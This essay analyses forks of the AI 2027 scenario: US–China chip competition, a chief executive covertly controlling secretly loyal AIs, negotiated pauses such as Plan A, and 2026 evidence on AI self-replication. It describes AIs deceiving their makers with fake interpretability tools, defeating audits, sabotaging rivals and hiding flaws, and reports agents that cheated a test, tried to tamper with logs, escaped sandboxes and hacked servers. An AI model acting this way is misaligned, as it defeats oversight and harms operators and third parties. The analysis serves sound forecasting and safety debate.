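| 80% | 6 months | 8 months |
| 90% | 9 months | Not given |

*AI 202X* calls the assumption behind the first row biased, and AI 2027's account of smuggled Taiwanese chips supports the lower rows. In those rows America keeps a lead of at least six months, compared with two months in AI 2027 when the committee votes. If China relies heavily on Taiwan, it would therefore gain little by invading. The estimates also assume that China's chip production grows fivefold every year. American production grows by half every four months before the war, which multiplies it by about 3.4 each year. At those rates China would overcome a fivefold disadvantage in production in about four years, even without a war.

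If the gap between the United States and China closes, America can no longer slow down alone without falling behind. Both countries might slow down, both might race, or one might slow down and end up with a weak aligned AI facing a strong misaligned one. *AI 202X* mostly follows a variant of the Race ending in which OpenBrain's AI has its own idea of a good future. Angel-3 wants to help people without making them redundant, and it deceives its makers with a fake tool for reading AI thoughts. It then builds Angel-5, which plans to offer DeepCent-2 a similar amount of resources to its own. In return, the Angels would control space colonisation and decide how DeepCent-2 may help humans. Angel-5 would expose DeepCent-2's misalignment if it refused, so Angel-5 expects it to accept. The two would then design a Consensus-1 together. The threat is weaker than Angel-5 thinks, since DeepCent-2 could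 expose Angel-5 as well.

*AI 202X* is closer to a decision tree than a story, and the invasion is only one of its branches. The scenario also changes the economy and the AI's goals, so the equal division can't be traced to the war. The forum post *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* has a more decisive outcome but is only a sketch. In it, China takes Taiwan, the American AI boom collapses, and China leads by 2030.

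An outright Chinese victory appears in *A 2032 Takeoff Story* (romeo, 2025), by Romeo Dean, who co-wrote AI 2027. The story starts afresh and has a slower timeline, so it isn't a fork. Dean spent three Sundays writing down the course of events he considered most likely, and he admits that the endings are weak. In one of them, China has an aligned superintelligence and can impose its will on the world. It punishes some American generals for reckless or unethical conduct, but only by denying them a share of the galaxies. Dean thinks this is roughly the most likely way China would use such power if it had it. Kokotajlo agreed that it might be the most likely outcome but was "quite worried about much worse outcomes".

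### The dispute over the American lead

Max Harms of MIRI didn't expect China to clearly fall behind or to need the 2026 awakening described in AI 2027. Philip, host of the YouTube channel AI Explained, thought the scenario underestimated the chance that China would match or overtake the United States. The AI Futures Project found that many people shared this doubt and promised a fuller answer.

The AI Futures Project's response, *Why America Wins*, is mostly about chips. *Why America Wins* estimates that the United States had 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China had 15%, and expects these shares to change little through 2027. But a race depends on how many chips a single project controls. Google had about 15% of the world total, OpenAI 5–10%, and DeepSeek barely 1%. If China pools 10% of the world's chips and the leading American company has 15–20%, that company has only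 1.5 to 2 times as much computing power as the Chinese project. The AI Futures Project considers this a cautious estimate of America's lead, because it assumes that America enforces its export controls badly and hardly pools its chips.

Later figures on chips support the project. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives the United States 77% of the world total and China 12%. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the American advantage at ten to one and growing, though its author, Scott Alexander, also worked on AI 2027. If China pools two-thirds of its chips, as the project assumes, DeepCent would have about 8% of the world total on RAND's figures and about 5% on Alexander's, and the American leader would have roughly two to four times as much. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, four American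 companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned about $53 billion over three years. The difference is large even allowing for the comparison of four companies with one.

The evidence on models is less favourable to the United States. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Lennart Heim, who leads RAND's work on computing power, expected Chinese models to match American ones within the year but thought America would keep its advantage in chips. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* accepts that Chinese models are close and attributes this to talent, loopholes in the export controls, and distillation, which here means training a model on a rival's answers. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies and wants tighter controls, so it has a reason to play down those companies' own work, though it does admit that talent matters.

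Chinese models that nearly match American ones are only weak evidence that China would keep up in a takeoff like AI 2027's. As RAND points out, even American companies used only a fraction of their computing power to train their best models. A takeoff needs much more for other purposes. In June 2027, OpenBrain uses 6% of its computing power to run 250,000 copies of Agent-3 and another 25% for experiments. A country with enough chips to train one excellent model might not have enough for these other uses. Distillation requires access to the rival's model, so it would help much less once a company kept its best AIs to itself, as OpenBrain does.

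The project's argument about talent is less convincing. The AI Futures Project calculates that a thousand times as many researchers, all as good as the best humans, would speed up progress only 25 times. It concludes that a two- to fourfold Chinese advantage in talent would make little difference. But if each of those researchers is worth ten ordinary ones, and every doubling of talent speeds up progress by the same percentage, a fourfold advantage would make research about 1.6 times faster. That would matter a good deal, because DeepCent works at half of OpenBrain's pace. The project's better arguments are that America attracts talent from everywhere and that ideas leak quickly between companies.

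The project's case also depends on an early takeoff. It thinks China could make large numbers of its own chips by the early 2030s if America keeps enforcing its controls badly, and it concedes that China would be in a strong position if the takeoff came that late. Kokotajlo later moved his median for AGI to the end of 2030 for a time, which put about half of his probability after that date, when the project's case is weakest.

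A reader of the post was surprised that it left out a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. An American lead could make China more likely to attack. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander suggests that if America were on course to reach superintelligence three months before China, China might strike American data centres, or the danger of a strike might persuade both countries to make a deal. China is in this position in November 2027 of the Race ending, but it doesn't attack even after the President refuses a deal. Nobody seems to have written a fork in which China attacks at that point.

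## A fork in which a company's chief executive takes control

In the AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, OpenBrain's AIs are obedient, and the danger comes from the chief executive they obey. Alex Kastner wrote this fork in the MATS programme and published it on 21 October 2025. The chief executive secretly has the AIs trained to serve him, and they pass this loyalty on to their successors. The government later believes it has taken charge of OpenBrain, but he ends up ruling the United States from behind the President.

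The chief executive does not gain sole control in either ending of AI 2027. Nobody controls the AIs in the Race ending, and in the Slowdown ending the chief executive has to share control with other executives and officials. Kastner borrows much of the takeover mechanism from Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a research report on how small groups could use AI to seize power. The report describes AIs that make each new generation of AIs secretly loyal to the same person until loyal systems reach the military and stage a coup.

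### What Kastner keeps and what he changes

The AI Futures Project's fork keeps AI 2027's companies, AI systems and pace, though Kastner thinks much the same could happen on a slower timeline. It opens in July 2027, when Agent-3 does most of OpenBrain's research, and the decisive act comes in August, a month before Agent-4 appears in the base scenario. Several later events from the base scenario, including the merger of the American companies and the division of space with China, also happen in the fork but benefit someone else.

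The main changed assumption is that alignment works in time, whereas in AI 2027 Agent-3 and Agent-4 are both misaligned. Kastner also assumes that checking an AI's goals remains harder than setting them, so nobody notices the coup.

Kastner admits that these two assumptions are in tension, because if nobody can tell what an AI wants, it is hard to know whether the training worked. Both could still be true if a training method were reliable but no test could distinguish an honestly trained model from one that had been tampered with. He says this combination is a fairly common view at the leading AI companies. Safety researchers tend to be more pessimistic about the first assumption, and Kastner thinks it may well be false.

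The other two assumptions are that one company has a commanding lead, as in AI 2027, and that its chief executive is hungry for power. Kastner leaves readers to decide how far-fetched the second is. Worry about such a person taking control is at least as old as OpenAI. Kastner cites an email, made public in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, in which co-founder Ilya Sutskever warned against a company structure that would let somebody become a dictator.

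### From the company to the government to one man

In July 2027 the chief executive expects the government to panic about AI soon and push him aside. He wants a good future for humanity, and he also likes being in charge. He lacks the skill to tamper with the AIs himself and doesn't dare ask his engineers, but he has private access to a version of Agent-3 that never refuses a request and keeps no logs. In August he orders it to do the tampering. A few compliant employees grant it the access it needs, believing that he is investigating spies. Agent-4 then appears to follow the Spec, OpenBrain's written rules for its models, but serves him.

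AI matters most at this step because it replaces the team of engineers a chief executive would otherwise need as accomplices, any of whom could refuse or talk. But he also relies on Agent-3's opinion that the plan will work. In AI 2027, Agent-3 flatters its users and covers up its failures, so its encouragement would be weak evidence that the plan would work. The fork therefore requires Agent-3 to have been aligned before the chief executive tampers with anything.

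Later in 2027 the President creates an Oversight Committee of officials and OpenBrain representatives. The chief executive loses his special access and has only one vote among several. Some members consider grabbing more power, but Agent-4 talks them out of it by exaggerating the risks. Agent-4 then builds Agent-5 and makes it loyal to the chief executive too. This is the same technical feat as in the Race ending, where Agent-4 makes Agent-5 loyal to itself.

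In early 2028 Agent-5 and the committee lobby for a single American project, and the President merges the companies, as in the Slowdown ending. The rival chief executives distrust their new partner and insist on having their own AIs audit Agent-5. The government agrees, but Agent-5 recognises the tests and defeats them. The rivals are somewhat envious, and officials attribute their remaining complaints to this.

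By late 2028 Agent-5 is advising nearly every ambitious person. It gives the chief executive better advice than it gives his rivals, occasionally sabotages them, and tilts social media in his favour. The armed forces are wary of Agent-5, so they ask it to design simpler AIs for their weapons. It hides flaws in them. A politician close to the chief executive wins the presidency and appoints him special adviser. The chief executive could now stage a coup but doesn't need to. He replaces the President's other advisers with his own people and comes to resemble a shogun, the military ruler who governed Japan in the emperor's name.

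China still has a weaker superintelligence, and its diplomats agree with the chief executive on how to divide Earth and space before the two presidents shake hands on it. Most people live in peace and prosperity. Kastner warns that such a dictatorship could turn out much worse, with a harsher police state or even genocide.

### The committee in the Slowdown ending

The AI Futures Project's AI 2027 had already addressed this temptation in its Slowdown ending. In November 2027, some of the executives and officials in charge fantasise about taking over the world, and a few could probably arrange for the AIs to be secretly loyal to them. None of them tries, because some have scruples and others fear that their allies or the AIs would betray them. The new AIs also reason in English, which would make a hidden loyalty much harder to disguise.

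The committee then rules that only the full committee, including the President, can approve changes to the Spec. It forbids the AIs from helping with unapproved attempts to change their successors' goals. It also lets every member read the logs of the others' conversations with the AIs, so that nobody can plot in private with superhuman help.

| | Slowdown ending | Kastner's fork |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the AIs obey | The Oversight Committee | The chief executive |
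| When the committee is set up | Before OpenBrain trains the AIs it ends up using | After the AIs have become secretly loyal |
| Whether people can check the AIs' goals | Yes at first, by reading their reasoning | No, and rival AIs can't either |
| The rival American companies | Merged into OpenBrain's project | Merged into OpenBrain's project |
| AI's role in the 2028 election | Mostly equal help for both sides | Promotes the chief executive and his allies |

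The two committees look similar on paper and differ mainly in when they arrive. In the Slowdown ending, the committee oversees the training of Agent-4's replacements, while in Kastner's fork it inherits AIs that already serve somebody. Agent-4's misalignment therefore helps protect the Slowdown ending from a coup, because it frightens OpenBrain into bringing in outsiders and going back to readable reasoning. Kastner makes a related point in a footnote, that a chief executive is less likely to take over if alignment is hard enough to require a government-led slowdown.

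The committee in the Slowdown ending is still a dangerous concentration of power. The summary of AI 2027 labels that part of the story "OpenBrain Committee Takeover". In 2028, the Vice President's opponent demands that Congress control the AIs, and the Vice President replies that Congress would be too slow. The committee keeps the election mostly fair, partly out of idealism and partly because a disgruntled member might go to the press.

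The AI Futures Project doesn't expect this arrangement to last, because the public would eventually realise how much power the committee has and demand it back. The committee would then have to surrender its control of the AIs or use them to end democracy, and the project considers both plausible. It sees some hope in a divided committee, since the AIs couldn't then act for one faction alone and Congress would still have some influence.

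They also describe how a chief executive could use his official authority to gain the AIs' secret loyalty. If the Spec requires the AIs to obey him, he can order them to make the next generation loyal to him personally, which probably wouldn't be illegal. This would be easier than the route in Kastner's fork, because nobody would have to switch off any monitoring.

### How likely the project thinks it is

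Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance of a chief executive using AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, assuming AIs themselves don't take over. They think the chance is higher if small groups count as well. These are guesses, and they cover every way a chief executive might do it. Kastner also posted *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* on LessWrong, where he called it one of a few stories that seemed about equally likely to him.

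The 2–20% range is conditional on humans keeping control of AI. In 80,000 Hours' July 2026 interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo said it was more likely than not that humans would lose control under current conditions. If the chance of keeping control is 50%, the range becomes 1–10% overall.

### Whether subtle influence would be enough

One commenter on LessWrong doubted that quiet favouritism could make anybody a dictator. He guessed that it could multiply a person's odds of success by no more than about ten, and thought those odds would start out tiny. On that estimate, someone with a 1% chance would get to about 9% and would still probably fail.

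Kastner replied that a chief executive already has power and prestige, and could take credit for much of what Agent-5 does for the world. The commenter thought this made it a different story. If the chief executive had a 10% chance of taking control without secret loyalties, the commenter argued, that would be alarming enough, and the loyalties would be a distraction. But the commenter's own factor of ten, applied to the odds, would raise a 10% chance to about 53%, so the loyalties would matter a great deal.

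Much of the disagreement was about how capable Agent-5 is. Another participant pointed out that AI 2027 rates it "wildly superhuman" at politics by December 2027. The commenter had assumed something weaker and conceded that an AI that good would probably succeed. He still doubted that an AI only as skilled as the best human politicians could do it. He compared its influence to TikTok's, which he thought could never have put a candidate friendly to China in power. Somebody else answered that Agent-5 is millions of coordinated copies, so it wouldn't need to be vastly better than people. Kastner tentatively agreed, since the copies would also know what every important person wanted.

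Another objection in the comments on *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* was that research shows how to nudge large groups, but not how to get particular individuals to do particular things. This is fair for the later chapters, where Agent-5 has to manage politicians one by one. The earlier steps need less persuasion. In the Slowdown ending, the President merges the companies without any secretly loyal AI pushing him, and talking nervous committee members out of a risky plot isn't hard.

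Kastner used a military coup in an earlier draft but dropped it because an AI that could defeat the human military with robots could probably find a gentler way. That seems reasonable, but it means his version depends on political skill, whereas Forethought's depends on weapons.

### Whether the AI would stay loyal

The chief executive can't tell whether the AI is loyal to him, a problem he has also created for everyone else. As the AI Futures Project points out in its fork, an AI that serves him looks exactly like one that is using him and will turn on him later. Testing doesn't help, because Agent-5 passes every test in either case. If he was 80% confident at the start that the training had worked, he should still be 80% confident after a hundred clean results. Kastner hopes this uncertainty will deter people, but it might not deter someone who expects to lose his company anyway.

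A commenter on LessWrong thought that secret loyalty would itself damage alignment. To pass the loyalty on, Agent-4 has to learn to give its successor goals that the company's monitors don't detect, and it could use the same skill to pass on any goals, including its own. The commenter guessed that training an AI to deceive everyone but one man would make it less trustworthy in general. I find no good answer to this in the story, which requires an AI that is an expert schemer but perfectly honest with the chief executive.

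On the AI Futures Project's blog, a reader wondered whether companies might aim for this kind of loyalty because it is simpler to align an AI to one person's wishes than to something like "western liberal democracy". The reply was that aligning a superintelligence to one person probably already includes the hard part of the problem, and that nobody knows how to do it.

### What would stop a chief executive

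Kastner thinks a sufficiently concerned government could prevent such a coup, and that this would be considerably easier than preventing misalignment. His plot supports this view because the coup relies on ordinary security failures, in that one man can collect too many permissions and one AI understands the whole monitoring system. He recommends early transparency, tamper-proof oversight of everyone at the company, and making internal models follow the Spec too. But the government would have to act early, because by the time the rivals audit Agent-5 in 2028, good intentions and full access no longer help them.

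Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that companies should publish how they train their AIs, so that outside experts could see which traits the training rewards. Showing this only to the government would move the problem to the White House, where a president might secretly order the AIs to side with him in a constitutional crisis. Independent auditors would be much better than nothing, but companies or governments could corrupt them. He didn't think even full transparency would stop a president who wanted to be a dictator.

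A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog asked for a version with a president in the leading role, and another in which the committee's members fight each other. The reader also suggested a version with two or three equally advanced companies, only some of which have power-hungry leaders. Veld's later fork has the rival companies, but none of their leaders tries to seize power.

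## Forks in which governments stop or restrain the race

In the Race ending, China offers concessions in return for a pause, and the American President turns them down. *Shanzson AI 2027 Timeline* follows that ending until early 2028, when a series of disasters turns Congress against the AI companies. In this version, the two countries agree on a pause in 2029. The AI Futures Project published its own story of a deal, Plan A, in July 2026, but presented it as a recommendation.

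### A robot kills somebody at home

Shanzson wrote his timeline after reading an exchange about AI 2027 between Kokotajlo and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Kokotajlo had challenged Buterin to write his own version of events, and Shanzson decided to do so himself. He agreed with Buterin that AI 2027 may underestimate people's ability to coordinate and defend themselves.

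The fork already differs from AI 2027 in a few ways before 2028. In mid-2026, coding agents get into the files on thousands of computers and infect a few with malware. Regulators take little interest, but open-source programmers build defences that mostly work, and online collectives raise money for safety research and lobbying. In 2027, the Chinese government prioritises control of its AI over speed. It replaces or prosecutes dozens of researchers, and its progress slows a little.

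In Shanzson's fork, a humanoid robot running Agent-4 or a similar system kills a person at home in early 2028. Robots in a special economic zone kill many people, choosing them by race and gender, and a military drone swarm hits the wrong target, with many deaths. Shanzson thinks any one of these events would be enough to make regulators act. The Justice Department forces OpenBrain to pause, Congress makes safety tests compulsory, and some states ban frontier models and humanoid robots. The military stops using autonomous weapons that it can't rely on.

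By mid-2028 humanoid robots are allowed to work only in licensed factories, but the President has let OpenBrain resume its race against China. Later that year Zeta, a struggling rival, releases a virus it secretly developed with a pharmaceutical company, hoping to damage its competitors. Millions of people catch it within days, and rumours spread that OpenBrain is responsible. In January 2029 a new president takes office, seizes OpenBrain's models as national property and asks China to join a pause. China isn't interested until its death toll rises and its own AIs fail to find a cure. It then agrees to pause and reduce its computing power in exchange for American drugs and vaccines.

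The first killing fits badly with the Race ending, in which the AIs spend 2028 earning people's trust. Agent-5 would have strong reason to catch a dangerous fault before the robots went on sale. Shanzson explains the killing as more of an accident than a plot, because each robot develops its own personality from the people around it. This would be more plausible if Agent-5 were careless.

The later events are easier to believe, including how quickly the regulation loses its force. Three disasters delay OpenBrain by only a few months because the rivalry with China continues. The four hospital deaths in Veld's fork have a more lasting effect because they lead to research that a careful company can use.

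Shanzson gives China a clear reason to sign in 2029. He explains less about why the new president wants a pause so much more than the old one did, and writes that humans have to "just somehow manage to coordinate well" until the change of president. He expects AI to stay mostly under control for at least five years, though he admits that nobody can tell whether countries and companies have stopped. But a misaligned superintelligence already exists when the pause begins, and the pause only stops people from building a better one. Seizing OpenBrain's models puts Agent-5 in the government's hands, which is roughly where Agent-5 wants to be in the Race ending.

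### The steps of Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* starts from the present rather than from a date in AI 2027's plot, so it isn't strictly a fork. It first follows a similar but slower course, on which superintelligence would arrive in 2030. The United States and China change that course by making a deal in 2029, about a year before AI would have taken over AI research. In AI 2027's timeline, a deal at the same stage would come in autumn 2026, before China steals Agent-2 and a year before anyone has evidence against Agent-4.

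Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the deal in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Only a few companies can design or make advanced AI chips, so the two governments order those companies to sell only to licensed customers, and inspectors from both countries check that they do. The governments then use sales records and the electricity consumption of large data centres to look for chips already in use. The project estimates that they could find 98.5% of these chips. The chips go into licensed data centres that the other country's inspectors may enter, with monitoring equipment that would take another year or two to develop.

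AI companies also have to open up their research. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that they should be transparent about "everything but the model weights", so that outsiders can check their work. The deal also leaves each country able to destroy the other's computing power, but a country that did so would lose its own. The AI Futures Project calls this "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine.

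In the early 2030s, companies keep training better models, but only up to a limit that rises at the same rate in both countries. In the mid-2030s, they stop at about the level of the greatest human experts. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the plan doesn't assume these AIs are aligned. They work in data centres with connections so slow that copying their weights out would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries monitor them. Their main job is to solve alignment. Around 2040, once people are very sure the AIs are aligned, they give the AIs the final say over things like nuclear weapons and leave ordinary policy to human politicians.

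Alexander gives several reasons for not going more slowly. Arms control agreements tend to fall apart. The nuclear deal with Iran, for example, barely lasted two years. As chips and algorithms improve, a dangerous AI will eventually need so little hardware that inspectors can't find it. And a country that hid the missing 1.5% of its chips could use them to develop AI in secret, though the project estimates that this would take more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion.

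The monitored chips would outnumber the hidden ones by about 65 to 1. That ratio is much safer than the one under the treaty enforced by Consensus-1 in Veld's fork, where hidden chips could at first amount to half of the legal ones. The ratio should improve as companies add monitored chips. But if the deal collapsed, both countries could start racing again with far more computing power than they had when they signed it.

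### What counts as an objection

Shanzson asks what would happen, while Plan A is mainly about what should be done. The AI Futures Project says it is recommending the plan but predicting its effects. Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A* that America is wise "by narrative fiat", while other countries behave as they naturally would and try to thwart America when they have a reason to. An objection can therefore matter a great deal for one story and hardly at all for the other.

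| Objection | Against Shanzson's timeline | Against Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| The United States wouldn't do this | Makes the story less likely | Makes the plan less useful, but doesn't show that it is wrong |
| China wouldn't do this | Makes the story less likely | Makes a prediction in the plan less likely |
| The result would be bad | Irrelevant | A reason to reject the plan |
| Another policy would work better | Irrelevant | A reason to prefer that policy |

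Critics can also dispute the economic predictions in Plan A. A yearly payment to every citizen, tied to computing power, grows eightfold each year, from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. Even wise decisions by the United States would not produce that growth if the economics is wrong.

The authors know that Congress is gridlocked and that relations with China are tense. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen. That is a fair answer if the objection is only that the plan is unlikely. But a plan has to be possible to be useful, and the AI Futures Project claims in its announcement that Plan A is "plausible enough to aim for".

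A reader of that announcement thought the politics needed more work. The plan seems to require American leaders to accept by 2028 that a race to superintelligence is under way and that AI policy is inseparable from policy towards China. The reader doubted most politicians would make this connection. They also asked why a frightened government wouldn't simply take over the AI companies, which would be legally possible and probably popular.

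The Croatian news site tportal's *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'* reports that Kokotajlo, too, predicts an American president will one day panic about AI, and that he hopes people will already be discussing ideas like Plan A by then. That is a reasonable hope, but a panicked president might well prefer a simpler measure, like the President in the Slowdown ending, who gives OpenBrain its rivals' computing power.

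### Whether China would sign

Plan A argues that China would accept a deal because it has the same reasons as America to fear AI and, being behind, would gain from an enforced tie. AI 2027 supports this part of the plan, since the obstacle to a deal in that scenario is in Washington. Plan A assumes that this obstacle has been removed.

A critic on LessWrong, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, was less sure that China would want a deal. The critic put the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months, and didn't know whether it would grow or whether China would see it as dangerous. China leads in batteries, robots, electricity and many other industries, so it might not expect to lose, and might then reject such an intrusive treaty. One of Plan A's authors conceded that this would weaken China's motive, but said that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal. That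 is true, but both countries have to agree, which is probably most likely if the gap is small enough that the leader still worries about losing, but large enough that the other country does too.

The same critic objected that the deal has no procedure for settling disputes. In one Plan A episode, set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AIs to keep learning on the job. American regulators want to ban it, but Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban that binds both sides. The critic thought that countries able to wreck each other's economies would want better rules before signing, and saw no reason to expect such bargaining to produce wise decisions.

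The author replied that the team had debated how much structure to add, would welcome a better proposal, and still thought the arrangement was better than the present situation. This answers the complaint that the plan is bad, but not the complaint that China would refuse to sign, which is about one of the plan's predictions.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also weaker than it looks. The critic pointed out that no instrument can detect that an AI project has become dangerous the way radar detects a missile launch, so governments would have to rely on experts who disagree. China might also fear an erratic American president, or decide that it could win by triggering the destruction itself, since its economy depends less on chips.

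### Whether the result would be good

Monitoring every data centre lets governments read almost everything people ask an AI. Plan A limits this by letting some services keep no record of their users' requests. But *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* cites a worldwide cap on fully private use equal to 100,000 H100 chips, about a millionth of the 100 billion for use without that protection. One of the plan's authors replied that it would still work with a much larger private share, and that surveillance would be worse under most alternatives.

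Another participant in that discussion argued that whoever carries out such a plan will always have a reason to drop the parts that limit their own power. This objection is hard to answer within Plan A. The America in the plan makes only good choices, so it would keep those limits, but the plan makes no such assumption about China, and a real American government wouldn't be so wise.

Other critics want a stricter plan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes the text of a treaty that would hold back superintelligence until people can develop it safely. The paper accepts that the treaty would give up America's lead, risk leaking sensitive information and impose costs on industry, but argues that racing would be worse. In a forum discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, someone who had worked on the scenario preferred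 to restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve, which might by itself gain 15 to 30 years. That would also leave fewer chips for a race if the deal failed.

Someone else in the discussion feared that open research would produce an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware, making control of the big data centres useless. They wanted criminal penalties for spreading such knowledge, and Chinese and American officials posted in each other's laboratories. The AI Futures Project's side replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that both governments would know the secret algorithm, and each could run it without the other finding out. The proposer agreed that this would still be very bad news, and put the chance of human extinction within three years at 95% even then.

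## The forks' dated claims and what had happened by late 2026

Some of a fork's claims are that an event will happen by a certain date, for example that China will invade Taiwan in late 2026. The rest are about what would follow if it did, for example a chip shortage lasting at least four years. If the date passes without an invasion, the claim about the date is wrong, but the claim about the shortage remains untested. Evidence would count against the shortage claim only if China invaded and chip supplies continued.

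A missed date counts more against a forecast the more confident its author was. Suppose that in early 2025 a reader thought the chance of a war over Taiwan by the end of 2026 was equally likely to be 30% or 5%. If no war comes, the reader's confidence in the 30% figure should drop only from 50% to 42%. If the higher figure had been 80% instead of 30%, confidence in it would drop to 17%.

Yitz wrote at the start that his timeline wasn't the most likely one, so missed dates don't count much against him. Ånestrand wanted to compare his scenarios with events and learn from the errors, so it makes sense to judge his dates more strictly.

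### No depression, no war and some public anger

In Yitz's story, a depression ruins most AI companies by the end of 2025. No such depression happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) quotes a September 2025 announcement that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning money at a rate of over $500 million a year and its usage had grown more than tenfold in three months. The $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend in 2026 is also evidence against a depression.

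China had not invaded Taiwan by late November 2026. Yitz's date for the invasion would not pass for another few weeks, but the conditions that keep the United States out of the war in his story were missing.

Yitz's prediction of public anger was more accurate, though he expected it to be about films, jobs and the price of graphics cards. According to the State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, opposition to data centres became an American campaign issue in 2026 and critics won primaries, though their effect on the November elections was still unclear when the review came out. In Yitz's story, the anger helps produce a presidential order limiting OpenBrain's chips, whereas the actual presidential order of December 2025 put pressure on states that regulate AI.

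None of this is surprising if each shock had a 30% chance of happening, the AI Futures Project's illustrative figure. The chance of avoiding both a crash and a war would then be 49%, if the two are independent. Yitz's account of how a war would hold back AI is as plausible as it was in 2025.

### Whether an AI could copy itself in 2026

Ånestrand expected that in early 2026 an AI would be able to copy itself and keep running without human help, that a model capable enough to do this would be openly released about six months later, and that there would be about 100,000 rogue AIs by November.

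The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had studied the necessary skills in 2025. *RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, divided them into obtaining resources, copying the weights out, installing them on other computers, and staying there for a long time. It tested leading models on 86 tasks and found that they posed no credible threat yet but were improving rapidly. The models were good at obtaining computing power, for example by navigating a cloud provider's website, but struggled to install copies and to keep their access to the machines. AISI also cautioned that a model could pass every task separately and still fail at the whole process.

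In May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of its attempts at a replication task set by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities. The task was to break into other computers and get a working AI model running on them. Claude copied a model that anyone can download, not itself, since its own weights aren't public. The website Live in the Future points out that the test was easy. The researchers told the AI to replicate, and nobody reviewed its commands. The target machines had chips good enough to run a model, and their software had security holes that a competent administrator would have closed.

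The researchers' instruction matters little for Ånestrand's fork, because people in his story also launch the AIs with instructions to spread. The weak targets and the length of the test matter more. The length matters because an AI that gets onto a machine still has to stay there and cover its costs, which the models AISI tested had difficulty doing.

Anthropic's October study came closer to what the fork needs. Banyan Hill's *The AI That Refuses to Die*, an investment newsletter, describes two tests. In one, the researchers split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 cheap TV boxes. It ran, but produced only 0.39 tokens (pieces of words) per second, so a thousand-token answer would take about 43 minutes. In the other, GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, installed a smaller model, rather than itself, across a network of eight simulated devices. It reached all eight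 in four of five trials and seven in the other, but the researchers had made the devices easy to get into.

By late 2026, AI models could do parts of what the fork requires, but no published test had shown one doing all of it. According to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), Anthropic found that models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual tasks but struggled to complete the whole process reliably. Anthropic thought they might manage it by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate. If Anthropic is right, Ånestrand's prediction was off by less than a year, but Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's post.

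### Why there was no wave of rogue AIs

The open release is harder to score. If GLM-5.2 is "sufficiently capable" in Ånestrand's sense, the release had happened by October at the latest, and his claim about what follows is doubtful because the wave he predicted had not come. If it isn't, he was wrong only about the date. The latter is more likely, since GLM-5.2 had only shown its skill against devices that allowed it access.

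The 100,000 rogue AIs did not appear. As of June 2026, the Rogue AI Agent Tracker, an anonymous website, had recorded no public outbreak, no AI that funded itself, and none that lasted in the wild. In October, *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) listed break-ins and break-outs among things AIs had already done, but still called full escape hypothetical. A few rogue AIs could be running unnoticed, but 100,000 would be very hard to miss, particularly if they were attacking ports and power grids and governments were forming teams to hunt them, as in the fork.

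After a series of outages in November, the US Homeland Security Secretary was already willing to suspect AI, repeating an unnamed contact's theory that a superintelligence might be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that the investigations pointed instead to a router installation, a software bug and a lack of network capacity.

The missing population is weak evidence of how quickly one could grow later. In the fork, the number of rogue AIs doubles about every six weeks. *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices*, in Tom's Guide, quotes Anthropic describing its own hypothetical replicator as slow, "with a doubling time of days". If that meant three days, a hundred copies could become 100,000 in a month, as long as they didn't run out of vulnerable devices. The same growth would take well over a year at the fork's rate.

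### Agents that broke the rules on other people's computers

Many AIs took unauthorised actions in 2026. The best-documented case began with a test of hacking skills at OpenAI. After six days at the company, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt reported on the case in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AIs under control.

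Greenblatt (2026) summarises what happened. Within four hours, the agents found a way to cheat on any task in the test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the cheats, including by trying to tamper with logs. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them, in supposedly separate test environments, helped each other through an unapproved message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and ran code on dozens of its servers. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on 19 July, six days after the attack ended.

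Other incidents differed mainly in how the AIs got online.

| Incident | How the AIs reached the internet | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents, July 2026 | They broke out of a test environment | Hacked Hugging Face while trying to beat a test |
| Anthropic's models, disclosed in July | A contractor gave them access by mistake | Got into the systems of three organisations |
| Models in AISI's tests, disclosed in August | AISI gave them access on purpose | Invented identities to get malicious code into a software project |
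| Agents on Tencent's cloud, disclosed in October | They were there to browse the web | Probed protected systems to find the most popular entrance to a zoo |

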